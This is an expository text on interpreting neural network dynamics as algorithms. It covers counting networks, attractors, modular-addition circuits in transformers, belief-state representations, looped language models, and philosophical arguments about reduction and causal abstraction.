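This is a weaker result than deriving the algorithm from the network. The model's form came from the analysis of the GRU, but its weights were trained on the reviews. Its accuracy therefore shows that an algorithm of this form can do the task well, but not how often the model agrees with the GRU on individual reviews. On IMDB the model scored higher than the GRU, 90.75% against 89.63%, so the two must disagree on some reviews.

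### Counting by contraction and expansion

A network that recognises strings of n *a*s followed by n *b*s has to count exactly. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained recurrent networks that count symbols through their trajectories. Rodriguez et al. (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, showed that a simple recurrent network can process such a language by counting up and then down. The network's state contracts towards one fixed point as it reads *a*s and expands away from another as it reads *b*s, and the distance from the relevant fixed point encodes the count.

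The distance in the earlier counter starts at 1, halves with every *a* and should double with every *b*. Suppose training produced a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, and the network signals the end of the string once the distance rises above 0.7. After n *a*s and n *b*s the distance is 0.95^n, which is 0.74 for n = 6 and just under 0.70 for n = 7. The network is therefore right up to n = 6, but for n = 7 it signals the end one *b* too late. A factor of 1.99 would extend the correct range to n = 71.

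Even a factor of exactly 2 doesn't protect the network from noise, because each *b* doubles any error. If the distance is too small by 0.001 when the *b*s begin, the error grows to 0.26 after eight *b*s, which is harmless, and to 0.51 after nine, which delays the signal.

The corrected algorithm here is a counter with a maximum. In *Watching the Transients*, Rodriguez and Elman (1999) treat a simple recurrent network as this kind of "limited counter". A limited counter is exactly right until it reaches its limit, unlike the leaky sum, which is slightly wrong almost everywhere. Training doesn't always produce such a solution, and further training can destroy one.

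Some networks do more than count up and down. *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) describes a network that learned a simple palindrome language, where its responses must depend on which symbols it has counted. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* describes solutions that also copy and store the count.

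### Number variables and the programs they fit

A trajectory that looks like counting shows only that the state correlates with the number. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) intervened on the count instead. Their networks read 1 to 20 demonstration symbols and then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. The numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 never appeared in training. All the networks they analysed were more than 99% accurate.

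The recurrent networks were compared with two programs. The Up-Down program keeps a single count that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and the program stops when the count reaches zero. The Up-Up program counts the demonstration and response symbols separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs also keep a Phase variable, which records whether the demonstration is over.

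The comparison is a test of causal abstraction. Suppose the Up-Down program's count is 3 at some point in one run and 7 at some point in another. Grant and colleagues learn a rotation of the state space that assigns certain coordinates to the count. They copy the values of these coordinates from the second run into the first and let the network continue. If the first run was already in its response phase, the network should now produce seven more symbols. The score is the proportion of trials in which every remaining symbol matches the program's output.

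When the demonstration and response symbols were different, the Up-Down program matched the networks better than the Up-Up program. In an LSTM with 20 units, copying a single direction for each variable transferred the count in 82.6% of trials and the phase in 84.7%. Two of the units rose and fell closely with the count, but copying those units alone transferred it in only 39.9% of trials.

The match got worse as the counts grew and as the difference between the swapped counts increased. In the program, 17 and 18 are as distinct as 1 and 2, but in the network they apparently are not. Grant and colleagues call such variables "graded". They also note a possible confound, which is that small numbers occur more often in training, both for the network and for the rotation, because every count to 20 passes through them.

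The results were less clear when the demonstration and response used the same symbol. No rotation matched either program well in the GRUs. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of a rotation, both programs scored above 95%. Unlike a rotation, which keeps the variables at right angles to one another, a general linear map can define one variable partly in terms of others. This may explain why both programs fitted, since the single count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up. Another program scored only 72.2% and 89.4% on the two versions of the task, even with linear maps.

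The trajectories differ between cases that these scores do not distinguish. When the demonstration and response used different symbols, the state of a GRU moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger, and returned along a parallel line. When they used the same symbol, the state jumped to the start of the parallel line and moved forward again, at a speed that depended on the number. Neither program describes this movement. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that the programs' variables can be recovered from the state and used to control the network. They do not claim that the network has distinct variables like those in the other GRUs.

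### The fragility of continuous attractors

There is a more basic objection to describing any trained network as storing a quantity on a line. A set of fixed points that forms an unbroken line or surface is a continuous attractor, and almost any change to the weights destroys it, however small. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

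dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

If w is exactly 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative activations is a fixed point, so the difference x₁ − x₂ can hold any value between −1 and 1. If w is 0.99, the difference shrinks by about 1% per unit of time and falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 units of time. If w is 1.01, the difference grows until one unit is at 1 and the other at 0, so the memory can hold only two values.

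Training has no realistic chance of finding the exact weights needed for a perfect running sum, so trained networks can only approximate one. Ságodi and colleagues accept this but argue that the ideal system still explains how trained networks work. They rely on a theorem by Fenichel. If a continuous attractor is bounded, the dynamics are sufficiently smooth, and states off the attractor return to it quickly enough, then a slow manifold remains after a small change to the dynamics. This manifold is a curve or surface with the same shape as the original attractor, lies close to it, and still attracts nearby states. States on the manifold drift slowly, and trajectories can leave it only at its edges.

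Averaged over the stored values, the memory error after time t is at most t times the highest drift speed on the manifold. With w at 0.99, the difference between the two units changes by at most 0.01 per unit of time, so the error after ten units of time is at most 0.1. A claim of approximate reduction needs an error bound and a time horizon, and this result provides both. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that a change no larger than the drift speed would turn the slow manifold back into a continuous attractor.

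Researchers tested the theory by training simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 64, 128 or 256 units to remember an angle, either by adding up changes of direction or by remembering a target on a circle. In all the solutions, they found a slow manifold that matched the task. It was usually a ring on which stable fixed points alternated with saddle points, but some networks instead had slow cycles that formed a torus.

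Over the 256 steps used in training, the error stayed within the predicted bound. Networks that performed equally well over this period could differ greatly later, because the state eventually drifts to one of the stable points on the ring. With eight evenly spaced stable points, the final error can be as large as 22.5 degrees, and in the long run the network can only record which of the eight directions the angle was closest to. Without further input, the better algorithmic description is therefore a slowly drifting quantity over short periods and a finite memory over long ones.

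The experiments don't show that every network that stores quantities works this way. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden state during training, which favours attracting manifolds, and used networks with linear readouts, which exclude some other solutions. Their theorem applies only near a continuous attractor.

### Line and ring attractors as slow manifolds

The slow-point method also needs a better definition of a slow point. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that researchers choose the speed cutoff subjectively, and that linear approximations are not valid near points that are slow but not fixed. A linear approximation also cannot cover a region with several separate fixed points.

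They propose to use spectral submanifolds instead. The construction starts from a known fixed point and selects its slowest eigenvectors. Under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, there is a unique smoothest curve or surface that is tangent to these directions and that trajectories on it never leave. If it attracts nearby states, the movement along it captures the slow behaviour of the whole network. For a curve with coordinate η, the movement follows an equation such as

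dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + … + a₅η⁵

where the coefficients come from fitting simulated trajectories. Without inputs, an exact integrator has all coefficients equal to zero, and a leaky one has only a negative a₁. The higher terms allow a single curve to contain several fixed points.

Marraffa and colleagues use such reduced models to precisely define line and ring attractors. Their example of a line attractor is a network of 100 units that receives two sensory signals and a cue that selects which one to classify as positive or negative. Earlier researchers had described the network's slow points as a line attractor along which the input moves the state. Under the new definition, the line attractor without sensory input is the slowest spectral submanifold of a single stable fixed point. A ring attractor requires a closed curve. Ságodi and colleagues show that if the curve survives a small change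 in the weights, either stable points and saddles alternate around it or the state circulates without stopping.

When sensory input arrives in the decision network, the curve has two stable fixed points, which represent the two choices, and an unstable one between them. The outcome depends on which side of the unstable point the state starts from, and the input changes the outcome by moving that point along the curve. In one case, the input directly pushed the state towards the wrong choice, but the network still reached the right one. The reduced equation reproduced the network's trajectories with an average error of about 3%.

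The algorithm that follows from these dynamics compares the state with a movable threshold, which is a larger correction to a running sum than adding a leak. When the evidence is steady, both algorithms make the same choice and differ only in how the state moves. Marraffa and colleagues hold the input constant or add a little noise to it, whereas the words of a review change at every step, so it is unclear whether the sentiment networks would need the same correction.

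## Transformers and the question of what counts as their dynamics

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same update to a state of fixed size, so its state and the rule that changes it are clear. A transformer is harder to describe this way. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a small feedforward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. One pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights.

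### What could be moving

One option is to treat the layers as steps in time. If h_l is the residual stream before layer l, then

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Chemnitz and colleagues explain that if every layer of an additive network of this kind used the same function f, the layers would approximate the differential equation dh/dt = f(h) in discrete steps. A transformer's layers differ, so the matching equation is dh/dt = f(t, h), in which the function changes with depth t.

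Trajectories still make sense on this reading, but attractors do not, because an attractor describes where states end up in the long run and a pass stops after the last layer. Suppose the state is a single number, the first layer moves it halfway to 0, and the second layer moves it halfway to 2. Each layer has its own fixed point, but the state passes through each layer only once. Starting from 1, it goes to 0.5 and ends at 1.25. We can say only that the two layers bring states closer together, since two numbers that start 1 apart end up 0.25 apart.

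The commuting condition survives if each layer gets its own bridging map and its own rule:

π_{l+1}(F_l(h)) = G_l(π_l(h))

Here F_l is the whole update of layer l. This suits algorithms with a fixed number of steps, such as adding two numbers. It also gives researchers more maps to choose, so keeping the maps simple matters more.

Another option is to treat the text as the state. A transformer generates text by predicting the next token, appending it, and running again on the longer text. This process has no fixed points or cycles, because a text that keeps growing never returns to an earlier state. If the model can read only the last 1,000 tokens and always picks the most likely next one, the number of states is finite and the model must eventually repeat itself. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^4,699 states, so this guarantee has no practical value. If the model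 picks tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, the guarantee no longer holds. To get useful dynamics from a growing text, we need a map from texts to something of fixed size.

Some newer models, called looped or recurrent-depth models, run the same block of layers several times before they produce an output. For a given text, the update is the same on every pass and the state keeps its size, so the definitions of fixed point and attractor apply without change. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026), a stable fixed point marks the end of the model's reasoning.

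### Adding on a clock face

Treating layers as time has worked best for modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n. For example, when n is 12, as on a clock, 10 + 5 gives 3.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that a one-layer transformer does this using trigonometry. The network saw only 30% of the possible pairs in training but eventually answered the other 70% perfectly, according to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026). Let w = 2πk/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has three steps.

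1. Place each number on a circle, with a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the two angles, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

The network does this for several frequencies at once, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total. With a single frequency and n = 59, the correct answer would score 1 and the next-best answers 0.994, which leaves very little room for error. With the frequencies 17, 21 and 27 together, the correct answer scores 3 and the next-best answers score 2.32.

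According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda and colleagues' evidence included waves of three to eight frequencies in the network's weights, activations and attention. They also ran ablation experiments, which remove parts of the computation and measure the effect. Since the task has only n² possible inputs, or 3,481 for n = 59, researchers can check a proposed algorithm's outputs on all of them. Whether its intermediate steps match the network's is an open question, and later researchers mainly disputed the second step.

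### The Clock and the Pizza

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), called this algorithm the Clock and described another one, the Pizza. It places a and b on the circle in the same way but then takes the midpoint between them, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies either in the direction of half the sum or in the opposite direction. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs sum to 6 modulo 12, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the pizza. The network has to treat opposite directions alike, which it can do by taking absolute values.

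The Clock must multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The Pizza's weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 2 and 8, is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Using several frequencies helps. With n = 59, two numbers that are 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre at frequency 1, but 0.999 from the centre at frequency 2.

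Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with ordinary, learnable attention tended to learn the Clock, while networks whose attention weighted both numbers equally learned the Pizza. Some networks seemed to contain both.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents both as versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, a neuron tuned to one frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers, though the group has no sharp boundary. Several frequencies together leave only one answer.

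The number of frequencies this requires grows slowly. A theorem in the paper considers m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight are enough when n = 5,900. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding instead used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, and the paper doesn't explain why.

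Under this unification, the Clock and the Pizza can still be different ways of carrying out the procedure, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, goes further and argues that the Clock does not arise in ordinary training.

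Their argument starts from the finding that a neuron in the first hidden layer responds, before its ReLU, approximately as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If the two phases φ and φ′ are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

All the neurons with that frequency then depend on only two numbers, the two sums in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on four numbers, the coordinates of a and b on their separate circles, which together form a torus. The first layer does not contain the Clock's angle sum in either case.

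Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. For the frequency they examined in each, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the first-layer activity, as expected if the activity forms a disc. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair excited each neuron most. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, networks with learnable and uniform attention were only 0.024 apart. MLPs that add the two embeddings were 0.097 and 0.124 from these two kinds of network. MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side formed a torus instead of a disc. Even the smallest of these differences was statistically significant, so "the same" here means very similar.

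Treating the torus as the same kind of solution is more debatable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as one class because adding the positions of a and b turns the torus into the disc. But that addition discards information, since 10 + 5 and 5 + 10 land on the same point of the disc. The disc also has no separate coordinate for a, so an experimenter could change a alone only on the torus.

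The number of algorithms thus depends on what has to match.

| What has to match | Number of algorithms | How the networks divide |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for every pair | One | All successful networks together |
| Narrowing the answer down with several frequencies | One | All successful networks together |
| The operation that combines a and b, as Zhong and colleagues describe it | Two | Clock networks multiply; Pizza networks average |
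| The shape of first-layer activity | Two | Clock and Pizza networks form a disc; side-by-side MLPs form a torus |
| The exact frequencies and phases | Nearly one per network | Each network almost on its own |

These criteria don't form a single scale from coarse to fine. Counting by operation separates Clock networks from Pizza networks, while counting by shape groups them together and separates them from the side-by-side MLPs. Part of the dispute is also about fact rather than levels, namely whether learnable attention produces an angle sum before the first hidden layer. The geometric evidence suggests that it usually doesn't.

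Researchers have not settled on one description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still describes Nanda's network as a Clock. "The network runs the Clock" is therefore too vague for a claim of reduction until researchers specify which intermediate quantities must appear, and in which layer.

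### What a text says about its source

If the text is the state, the map to something of fixed size can come from the theory of prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a token with every move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After a token x, the belief η changes by Bayes' rule to

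η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three places in the cycle probability 1/3. If a 1 appears, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the observer gives probability 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If another 1 appears, it must be the random digit, so the fixed 0 is certain to follow. From then on, the belief cycles through the same three certainties as the text grows.

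A belief over three hidden states is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the beliefs that all possible texts produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream by fitting a linear map from activations to the correct beliefs. The projected activations closely resembled the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, the pattern collapsed, so the linear map could not have produced the fractal by itself.

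Another source reports a test of whether the network tracked more than the next token. The test involved 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The representations were spread over several layers and were not contained in the last layer alone.

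Taking text as the state limits what this apparently smooth reduction of Bayes' rule shows. The update then only appends a token, much as the binary parity network only stored its input, and the whole transformer becomes part of the bridging map. A match shows that the transformer's activations carry the right belief after each text, but not that the transformer computes this belief by applying Bayes' rule token by token. Showing that the later computation uses the belief would require an intervention.

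In fact, a single layer of attention can't apply Bayes' rule in this way. The rule needs the belief from the previous step, whereas attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out a version of the rule that fits this restriction. If S_d is the hidden state at position d and z_s is the token at position s, the constrained belief is

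Pr(S_d) + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | z_s) − Pr(S_d)]

The sum runs over all tokens up to position d. Each token contributes a correction, which is what an observer would learn about the present state from that token alone.

The repeating source shows how the constrained rule differs from the exact one. After two 1s, the exact rule gives a probability of 1 that a 0 comes next. The latest 1 alone gives a probability of 1/3, and the earlier 1 alone gives 2/3. The constrained rule adds both corrections to the starting value of 1/3, which gives 2/3, and assigns the remaining 1/3 to a random digit. It correctly favours a 0, but because it treats each token separately, it still allows a random digit, which the two 1s together rule out.

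Piotrowski and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 follows the constrained rule in its attention step. In the example they analyse most closely, theory predicts that each token has 55% as much influence as the one after it, and the measured attention weights agreed closely. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the one Bayes' rule gives, but after the MLP they closely matched the Bayesian fractal.

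The architecture restricts the attention step to a corrected version of the algorithm, and the MLP then removes most of the error. Bayes' rule therefore describes the network's final activations well, but not the intermediate ones. Researchers can derive this correction from the architecture and the source without examining the trained weights, whereas they found the leak in a sentiment network by measuring its weights. The derivation requires a known source, though, and nobody has a hidden Markov model of ordinary language from which to make the same prediction for a large language model.

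### Models that loop

Looped models have fixed points in the usual sense, so researchers can test whether their states settle. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four such models on 256 grade-school mathematics problems. The models had been trained with between 4 and 32 passes through the loop, but the researchers ran them for 128 and measured how far each layer's output on each pass was from its output on the final pass. Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all settled quickly. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting, although its changes from one pass to the next also became small.

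After a loop settles, the state still changes from layer to layer. If the two layers that pull a number halfway to 0 and halfway to 2 run in a loop, the number ends up alternating between 2/3 and 4/3. The block as a whole has a fixed point at 4/3, but each layer's output settles at its own value. Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers. They also find that each layer's attention pattern becomes nearly constant as the state settles.

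Whether a loop settles depends partly on whether the model receives the original input again on each pass. Part of the update multiplies the old state by a matrix A, and in a linear approximation the state settles only if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size. Without the repeated input, A leaves the state unchanged, so its eigenvalues are exactly 1. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue has a size of 0.48. This analysis ignores the nonlinear part of the update, so Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes and replaced A with a single number. When that number was 0.25, the model behaved consistently for up to 128 passes. When it was 1, the model's activations kept growing and its predictions became worse beyond the trained range.

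Some states never settle. Jonas Geiping and colleagues had earlier reported orbits, where the state keeps circling, and "sliders", where it keeps drifting in one direction. Blayney and colleagues counted these cases across a full test set of mathematics problems. In Huginn-0125, only 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. A long introductory prompt raised this to 0.14%, with at least one such token in 2.8% of the questions. The figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye, but these cases remained rare under other settings.

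None of this identifies the algorithm the models run. The closest thing to an algorithmic description in the study is a sequence of stages. In the converted Llama and in Parcae, each pass through the loop spreads attention across the text much as the layers of a comparable ordinary model do, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.81. The result for Parcae is more informative because it was trained from scratch, whereas the converted Llama inherited its layers from an ordinary model. Huginn-0125 settles just as reliably but shows no such resemblance, with a correlation of −0.24. Models that reach a fixed point can therefore organise their computation in quite different ways.

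It is also unclear whether an orbit carries part of the computation or is a slowly fading oscillation that only delays settling. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that looped models with the same design and equal performance can settle into different kinds of motion. FPRM, another looped model, is already designed to damp the oscillations around its solutions. If damping an orbit left a model's answers unchanged on difficult problems, an algorithmic description could leave the orbit out.

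## Whether the algorithm is identical with the dynamics

Deriving an algorithm from a network's dynamics does not yet show that the two are one thing. The derivation of the gas law works whether temperature is mean molecular energy or merely rises and falls with it, and the same is true of the parity automaton and the regions that match its states. Someone who claims identity needs at least these premises:

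1. The network runs an algorithm that is simpler than the network itself.
2. The bridging map from the network's states to the algorithm's states is unique, or nearly so.
3. The map pairs two descriptions of one thing, rather than two things that always occur together.

If all of them are true, the algorithm's states are regions of state space and its steps are movements between those regions.

### One thing or two correlated things

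Suppose a parity network contains a spare unit that records the current parity but sends no signals to the other units or to the output. The sign of this unit matches the automaton's state on every run. But flipping the sign leaves the later outputs the same, whereas changing the automaton's state would change all of them. The spare unit is therefore only correlated with the state *odd*, which some other part of the network carries.

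In the hand-built parity unit with a = 2, by contrast, moving from *even* to *odd* requires changing the sign of h, and changing the sign changes all the later outputs as the automaton predicts. This leaves no separate algorithmic state for the sign to be correlated with. The argument is from economy and is not a proof, since someone could still insist that the state and the sign are two things that no experiment can separate. However, few people find the same view attractive for light and electromagnetic waves.

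A better objection is that the parity automaton is an abstract object, which someone could have written down before anyone had built a network. The automaton itself therefore isn't identical with any network's dynamics, but three more modest claims could still be true. The strongest, which philosophers would call a type identity, is that in every system that runs the automaton, being in *odd* is the same property as having a state in a certain kind of region. A weaker claim is that in one particular network, being in *odd* is having a hidden state in one particular region. The weakest is that the network implements the automaton, which relates the two without identifying them, much as a performance relates to a score.

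Implementation also differs from identity in its logical form, because one program can implement two different algorithms. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, discusses two versions of Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both repeatedly replace a number with a remainder. One version finds the remainder by repeated subtraction, while the other doesn't specify how to find it. Every program that implements the subtraction version therefore implements both, but a program that uses long division implements only the less specific one. If implementing an algorithm meant being identical with it, the two algorithms would have to be identical with each other, and they aren't.

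A network that counts ones modulo four raises the same problem, because it implements both the four-state and the two-state parity machine and can't be identical with both. The states of the two machines don't raise this problem, because they can each be identical with a different region of state space. The count 0 is one region, and *even* is a larger region that also includes the states for a count of 2.

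### One algorithm, many dynamics

The argument from multiple realisation dates from the 1960s, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical with a type of brain state, because animals with very different nervous systems can presumably feel pain too. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in the 1970s. Every payment of money is some physical event, but handing over a coin and signing a cheque have no interesting physical property in common, so a bridge law for "payment" would have to link it to a long list of unrelated physical alternatives.

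Fodor also worried about the reverse problem, in which a reduction gives different psychological statements the same neurological translation. Adami follows him in *The mind as a computational system* (2017, written in 1985), arguing that such a reduction loses explanatory power. In a network, this would happen if two automaton states shared a region, which Casey's theorem rules out for networks that tolerate noise.

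Multiple realisation is harder to avoid. Even reordering a network's hidden units moves the region for *odd* to a different part of state space, so no single set of activations is *odd* across all networks.

Reductionists usually reply that reductions hold domain by domain. Temperature is mean molecular energy in a thin gas and something else in radiation, and this doesn't undermine the reduction of the gas law. In the same way, *odd* can be one region in one network and another region in the next. The reply is sound, but if every network is its own domain, each one needs a new derivation, and the derivations don't explain why networks with different weights behave alike. How serious this problem is depends on how much the dynamics vary among networks trained on the same task.

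Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks for *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). One task was the memory task that Ceni and colleagues used, but with three input channels and so eight memory states. The networks differed in design, activation function, size, regularisation and random seed, and one combination of design and activation function failed to learn one of the tasks. To compare the geometry of two networks, they looked for the linear transformation that made the networks' activity most alike. To compare the topology, they nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded which fixed points it moved to, which gave them a graph of the fixed points and the routes between them.

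The geometry depended strongly on the network's design and activation function. A trained network could even resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. The graphs were much more alike. On the memory task, all the designs converged on very similar graphs, and a representative network had eight stable fixed points near the corners of a cube, with saddles that directed the state towards them. On a task that required them to produce sine waves, the networks had one fixed point for each requested frequency, with a slightly unstable oscillation around it.

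This is good evidence that the number of domains is manageable, but it probably overstates the agreement somewhat. The researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, less than 10% of the total. On the third task, adding up one of two noisy signals, the topology still varied with the activation function, and gated networks spread the sum over many slow directions while simple networks used one. Some of the agreement also follows from the task, because a memory for eight items needs eight separate places to hold them.

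In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found much more variety. In one of their tasks, a network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing its own pulse. They trained 400 simple recurrent networks, using the same settings for all networks of a given size.

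Some networks start a countdown of about 50 steps at Ready, and Set moves them back to an earlier point in the same countdown. If Set arrives after 30 steps, 20 steps remain, and the network has to jump back to the point where 30 remain. In other networks, Set sends the state to a separate part of state space. The difference hardly matters for the trained intervals, but when Set comes much too late, a countdown network responds before it arrives. The state of another network keeps circling until Set arrives.

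Turner and colleagues summarised each network as a graph in which each node groups states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks. The networks' activity on the trained intervals predicted the type of graph better than chance, but far from perfectly. The mix of types also varied with the networks' design, and the most common type among GRUs was rare or absent among simple networks.

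They suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They tested networks on unexpected inputs, and their tasks require an informative output only once, at the end, so the network can do different things before then. On the task of adding up a noisy signal, they too found differences of degree rather than of kind.

Only some of this variety is multiple realisation of an algorithm. The countdown and the two-part solution are different algorithms for the same task, so a reductionist would expect their dynamics to differ. A better example of multiple realisation is a task in which networks had to compare two pulses separated by a delay. One network stored the size of the first pulse at approximate fixed points and another stored it in cycles, but both seem to follow the same procedure of storing a value and comparing it with the next.

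An identity of types therefore faces a dilemma. If the type is "having a fixed point for each stored value", it leaves out the network that uses cycles. Defining it instead as "having regions that the update carries into one another as the algorithm prescribes" includes every network that runs the algorithm, but only because this definition restates the commuting condition. Casey's theorem supports an intermediate position, since tolerance of noise implies something definite about a network's regions and attractors. This constrains the dynamics but does not make them the same in every network.

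### One network, many algorithms

Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave the best-known arguments that almost any physical system implements almost any algorithm. Suppose a stone cools through four different temperatures in four seconds. If we label the first, second and fourth *odd* and the third *even*, the stone goes through the same states as the parity automaton does on the stream 1, 0, 1, 1.

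This labelling covers only one run. If the stream had been four zeros, the stone would have cooled in the same way and the match would have failed. The commuting condition must hold for every input, so it excludes the stone. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that David Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the algorithm's state. But covering every input is not enough, because the network that merely stores its input as a binary number satisfies the commuting condition for parity with a suitable map.

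### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction adds the requirement that interventions match. A causal model consists of variables and a mechanism for each, which computes the variable's value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by fixing the variable at a chosen value. A high-level model H abstracts a low-level model L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on L. Here Run gives the values of all the variables, τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω translates the intervention. This resembles the commuting condition, with interventions in place of time steps.

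Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for AA and BB and for AB and CD, but no for AA and BC. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

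A simplified version of their network has four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The output is |u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄|, and an output of zero means yes. The map sets B₁ to 1 when u₁ and u₂ are equal, and B₂ to 1 when u₃ and u₄ are equal.

We can test the map by running the network on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is 1, meaning no. We then run it on 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match, so u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, and copy these two values into the first run. According to the algorithm, this changes B₁ to 0, which equals B₂, so the answer should become yes. The network's output does become |0 + 1 − 0 − 1| = 0, meaning yes. If we copy only u₁, the output stays at 1, which shows that B₁ depends on both units together.

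Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and Grant and colleagues used this kind of test on counting networks. The copied values come from a real run, so the test doesn't require activations that the network never produces.

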